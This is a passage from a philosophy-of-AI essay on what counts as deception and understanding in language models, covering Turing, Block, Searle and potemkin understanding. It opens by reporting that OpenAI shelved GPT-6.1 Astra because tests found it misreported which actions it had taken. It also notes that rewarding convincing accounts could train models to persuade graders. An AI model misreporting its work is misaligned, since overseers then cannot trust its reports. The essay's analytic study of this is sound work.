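In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model was not honest with testers about which actions it had performed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as "less reliable" at explaining those actions.

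None of the three reports gives the definition of deception that the tests used. Research papers often omit a definition too. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, in which 39 per cent of the papers offered no formal definition.

The reports' wordings differ in the same way as the descriptions from Dana's colleagues. "Less reliable" could describe a mistake, "not honest" implies that the model believed something other than what it said, and "deceptive" usually implies that it meant to mislead. A test that compared the model's account of its work with a log of its actions could have led to all three descriptions. Park and colleagues would count the mismatches as deception if they were systematic and served some outcome other than the truth, such as getting a task marked as complete.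 To apply the traditional definition, testers would also need evidence that the model had the facts right and wanted the user to believe otherwise.

They could collect some of this evidence by asking the model to summarise the same log when nothing depended on its answer. If it did so correctly, a misreading would be a less likely explanation. They could then vary whether an accurate account would count against the model and whether the user had already seen the log.

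According to Engadget, OpenAI plans to look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Graders with a complete log can reward accurate accounts, but if the log has gaps, rewarding accounts they find convincing could teach a model to convince graders whether or not its accounts are accurate.

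## Understanding as a test of the two kinds of definition

Dana's colleagues disagree about whether the assistant made a mistake or deceived her, but both descriptions imply that it understood her question. If "paid" meant nothing to it, it could neither misjudge the invoice nor lie about it. A behavioural definition of understanding is based on whether the assistant's replies make sense, and a structural one on how it produces them.

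### Replacing a person instead of a word

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with a judge, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's place, and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. Most people now use a simpler version, in which the judge has to tell a machine from a person. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that language models reliably pass short, controlled tests of this kind.

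Leibniz's substitution test replaces one word with another and requires every sentence to keep its truth value. Turing's imitation game is also a substitution test, but it replaces a person with a machine and requires the judge's error rate to stay the same. That rate depends on the judge, the questions and the time allowed. But nobody needs to understand "analytic" or "necessarily" to run the game, so it avoids Quine's circle. It relies instead on the judge's ability to recognise a sensible reply, and on the assumption that nothing could keep up such a conversation without understanding it.

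In Turing's example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The author replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing remarked that examiners use such questions to find out whether a student really understands something or has learned it parrot fashion.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that even a perfect record in such conversations would not amount to intelligence. He imagined a machine whose programmers have written down one sensible reply to everything a judge might type first, then to everything the judge might type next, and so on for an hour's conversation. If the judge types "Has Harlow Ltd been paid?", the machine finds that line and prints the reply stored beside it. If the judge then types "Why not?", the machine looks up the whole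 conversation so far and prints the reply stored beside that. Block said that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. The argument applies equally to understanding.

We can estimate how large the table would be. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, mentions that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows (10⁵)¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, sequences of ten words. Most are gibberish, and a single stock reply such as "I don't follow" could answer those. But even if only ten words made sense at each point in a message, there would still be 10¹⁰ sensible ten-word messages, and the table would need a separate entry for every possible history of the conversation.

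| Messages from the judge | Entries needed for the latest reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table would have about that many entries by the eighth message. A judge can easily send ten messages in five minutes.

A defender of Turing can reply that a machine nobody could build is no objection to a practical test, which is a good reply if the test is meant to provide evidence. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes. That is far too few to store 10²⁰ replies, so a model that size must work out most of its replies in a long conversation. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages word for word, but also produce text that is not in their training data. However, ruling out Block's table doesn't establish understanding,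 because a much more compact method can still rely on shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar cases.

This response does not save a purely behavioural definition. If understanding is just the capacity to give sensible replies, anything with that capacity understands, whether or not it could fit into our universe. Someone who accepts the definition therefore has to say that the table understands. We might distrust our intuitions about such an enormous object, but most people would rather add a condition on how the replies are produced, which would make the definition no longer purely behavioural.

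A structural definition can exclude the table because no state inside it contributes to more than one reply. If an engineer changed the entry for "Has Harlow Ltd been paid?" from "Not yet" to "Yes", the machine would still list the debt to Harlow when the judge opened with "What do we owe?"

### Explaining a concept and then misusing it

A behavioural test can be more demanding than Turing's if it looks at which errors occur together. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and will also write haikus with the wrong number of syllables. So if someone gives the right definition, we can usually trust them to write haikus that follow it.

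They treat a concept as a rule for sorting pieces of text into valid and invalid cases. An interpretation f gives each text x the value 1 or 0, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions, S, that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

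In other words, the model passes the exam but still gets other cases wrong.

The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce their own examples, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit. The table covers only the concepts a model defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would give a value of 1.

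| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. In a further experiment, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, said which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

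The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. (It also mistakenly halves all three rates in the table, although only the first had been doubled.) Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, but this improved performance on further examples only modestly. Their claim that no human would give such a combination of answers still seems too strong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Some who classified it correctly still called it "less even" than 400.

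The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models show related gaps, though in tasks that don't begin with a definition. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) spoiled the reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems but kept the right answer, for example by shuffling the steps or deleting an essential one. Nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. When grading the spoiled solutions, GPT-5 detected a problem in 51.6 per cent of them, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4 per cent.

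In one spoiled solution, a student appealed to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and simply asserted that Jeff had 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks after reading into it an equation the student had not written.

Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 people, who solved 80.8 per cent of the problems and caught 74.5 per cent of the spoiled solutions. Claude Fable 5 caught a larger share than the people did, although the people's problems came from an easier set. The models differ from people in how much worse they are at grading a solution than at producing one.

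*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently, using puzzles in which the solver infers the rule from examples and then applies it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. The second figure may be less bad than it sounds, because a solver with an independent 86 per cent chance of getting each case right would get all ten right only about 22 per cent of the time. But such a solver would almost never fail all ten, as Qwen3.5-27B did in nearly 7 per cent of the puzzles, so the model had evidently missed some rules altogether.

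Block's table would pass all these tests if its programmers had been careful. Patterns of error are evidence about how a system produces its answers, but they can't distinguish between two systems that make no errors.

### The right inferential roles

On a structural account, someone understands a word if she has a state with the right role in inference. For "overdue", this state should arise when she learns that an invoice was due on Monday, that it is now Wednesday and that nobody has paid. It should lead her to expect a late fee and, if she wants to avoid fees, to pay. Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a word's meaning consists in such a role. Millière and Buckner describe Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's proposal that language models can learn these roles from text, because people who use a concept reveal its connections to others. A term can be meaningful without referring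 to anything, as "perpetual motion machine" is. The theory faces the problem of meaning holism, because its defenders have to say which inferences matter to a word's meaning.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose three levels of understanding, each of which consists in making connections. Findings about the internal workings of neural networks are relevant to all three.

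| Level | What the system connects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures |
| State of the world | Facts that happen to be true, and changes in them | The Othello network's record of the board |
| Principled | Many separate facts, by means of a rule | The clock-arithmetic network's general method of adding |

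Interventions on the bridge feature and on the Othello network's activations support the first two levels. The evidence for principled understanding comes from a small network that only did addition, so it shows what training can produce but not what large models usually do.

Large models often seem to combine several methods. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Beckmann and Queloz see such parallel mechanisms as a reason to think these systems understand things very differently from us.

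The potemkin test would not detect this mismatch between explanation and method, because the model gets the sum right. A structural account can describe the mismatch and still be compatible with the model understanding addition, since a system can add in an unusual way.

Looking inside a model also helps to interpret its errors. Millière and Buckner suggest a procedure, using grammar as an example. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the model represented the subject as plural, and changing that state to "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably misrepresented the subject. If the state was already "singular", the fault lies in how the model used it. We could use the same procedure to find out whether GPT-4o's rhyme failed because the model represented the sounds wrongly or because it didn't use them when choosing a word.

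Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four openly available models. The models' activations carried some information about whether reasoning was valid, but did not reliably mark the spoiled solutions as invalid. When the experimenters replaced the activations for the correct final answer with those for a wrong one, the models often changed their verdict on the reasoning. On an inferential account, this is a defect in understanding, because a verdict on the reasoning should depend on its steps.

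### Symbols in a closed room

John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is an objection to both kinds of definition. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in pages of Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which characters to send back. One page is a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Another is a question about whether the man ate the hamburger. By matching shapes, Searle sends back the Chinese for "no", which satisfies the people outside, but he has no idea that the story was about a hamburger. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Unlike Block's objection, Searle's also applies to programs with the right internal organisation.

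Many people reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is not convincing, because the memorised program could contain states that track the hamburger even if Searle was unaware of them, just as he is unaware of how his brain parses English. But Searle is right that nothing in the story connects the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers.

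In a related objection, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes that is what she means. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant.

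They then consider the defence that a model's words get their meaning from their inferential roles. The best case for it is "and", whose role seems to consist of two rules: from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic component called an AND-gate has the same structure, and it may only be switching voltages. Its structure doesn't even determine which logical word it stands for:

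| First input | Second input | Output | If high is "true" | If high is "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| high | low | low | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| low | high | low | false and true: false | true or false: true |
| low | low | low | false and false: false | true or true: true |

The gate computes "and" under one reading and "or" under the other. They conclude that an output of "and" expresses the concept only if the sentences on either side of it already have meaning, and they deny that a language model's sentences do.

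This is a good objection to roles that relate symbols only to other symbols, and it resembles Newman's point about pure structure. It is weaker if the roles include inputs and actions. In Dana's assistant, the state for "paid" depends on records of real payments and affects whether money leaves the account, so we can't swap "paid" and "unpaid" as freely as we can relabel voltages. Millière and Buckner note that Block's own version of conceptual role semantics required links to perception and action, which language models don't have in any straightforward sense. An assistant that can open records and send money comes closer to having such links than a model that only continues text.

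Some of the evidence that models lack intentions is also doubtful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the word refers to. This is true of the first step, which converts text into numbers, but later layers adjust those numbers to fit the context. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

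Another of their arguments is harder to answer. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so the weights alone can't determine what a model's words mean. Someone who thinks meaning depends partly on a word's history can accept this and say that the two models' words differ in meaning because the words came from different communities.

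### A new name for Robespierre

A word's history might seem enough to give it meaning. When a photocopier reproduces a biography of Shakespeare, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even new sentences from a language model can inherit their meaning from human texts, provided the model is sensitive to what makes those texts intelligible.

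However, this does not explain how a model can introduce a name. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the figure, and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist.

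Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of the people who trained the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer. None of these works in every case. Readers' intentions are the most promising, but they would also seem to give meaning to a frog's croak that happened to sound like "rain" and reliably came before rainfall.

On the usual theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. If language models have intentions, there is no puzzle about "Marion Starlight", and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretivism allows models to have intentions. They judge an explanation in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions by how accurate its predictions are, how many situations they cover, and how easy they are to derive. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor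 of French history, we can predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours, which would be far harder to derive from the weights.

The case of "Marion Starlight" is some evidence for intentions, but not strong evidence. A sceptic can say that the name seems to refer only because readers recognise Robespierre in the description. The picture offers a better test. If the model calls one part of a drawing "the bolt", we can ask it to move the bolt, to draw the same scene without it, and to say what was next to it. Consistent responses would show that the name guides what the model does with that part, regardless of how readers interpret it.

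Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept this answer because, unlike interpretivists, they think that an intention requires an inner process in which concepts lead to speech. An objection to roles among symbols therefore raises the same choice between behavioural and structural definitions, this time of intention. Interpretivism also has trouble with Block's table. Lederman and Mahowald deny that the chatbot ELIZA has beliefs because we can predict its blunders better by describing it as a lookup table. Block's machine makes no blunders, and it is much easier to predict by ascribing beliefs than by consulting 10¹⁰⁰ entries. By Lederman and Mahowald's three standards, it seems to have beliefs.

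### Whether understanding comes in degrees

Some of these criteria give a yes or no, and others a matter of degree.

| Criterion | The answer it gives | What varies by degree |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass or fail | How often judges are wrong |
| Correct answers to every case, not just the keystone | No, if the system gets any case wrong | The share of cases it gets wrong |
| Inferential roles, with three levels | A separate answer for each concept and level | How many of the right inferences the state supports |
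| Searle's condition | No, for anything that only runs a program | Nothing |
| The speaker's intentions | No, if the system has none | Nothing, if it has none |
| Interpretivism | Yes, if ascribing attitudes explains the behaviour well enough | Accuracy, range and ease of prediction |

Someone has to choose the threshold when a criterion turns a measurement into a yes or no. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning, though people often treat this prediction as a pass mark. The potemkin definition requires perfection, so someone who takes 798 for an odd number would count as not understanding "even". The rates that Mancoridis and colleagues report are more informative than the yes or no this definition gives.

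Beckmann and Queloz recommend moving beyond the yes-or-no question of whether a system understands, which seems right for practical purposes. Dana's engineer can check separately whether the assistant defines "overdue" correctly, recognises late invoices, and includes the late fees in its forecast. If it defines the word correctly and flags nine late invoices in ten but always leaves out the fees, she knows which connection to repair. Neither Searle nor Hattiangadi and Schoubye would count the repair as progress towards understanding, because on their view the assistant's symbols would still mean nothing to it.
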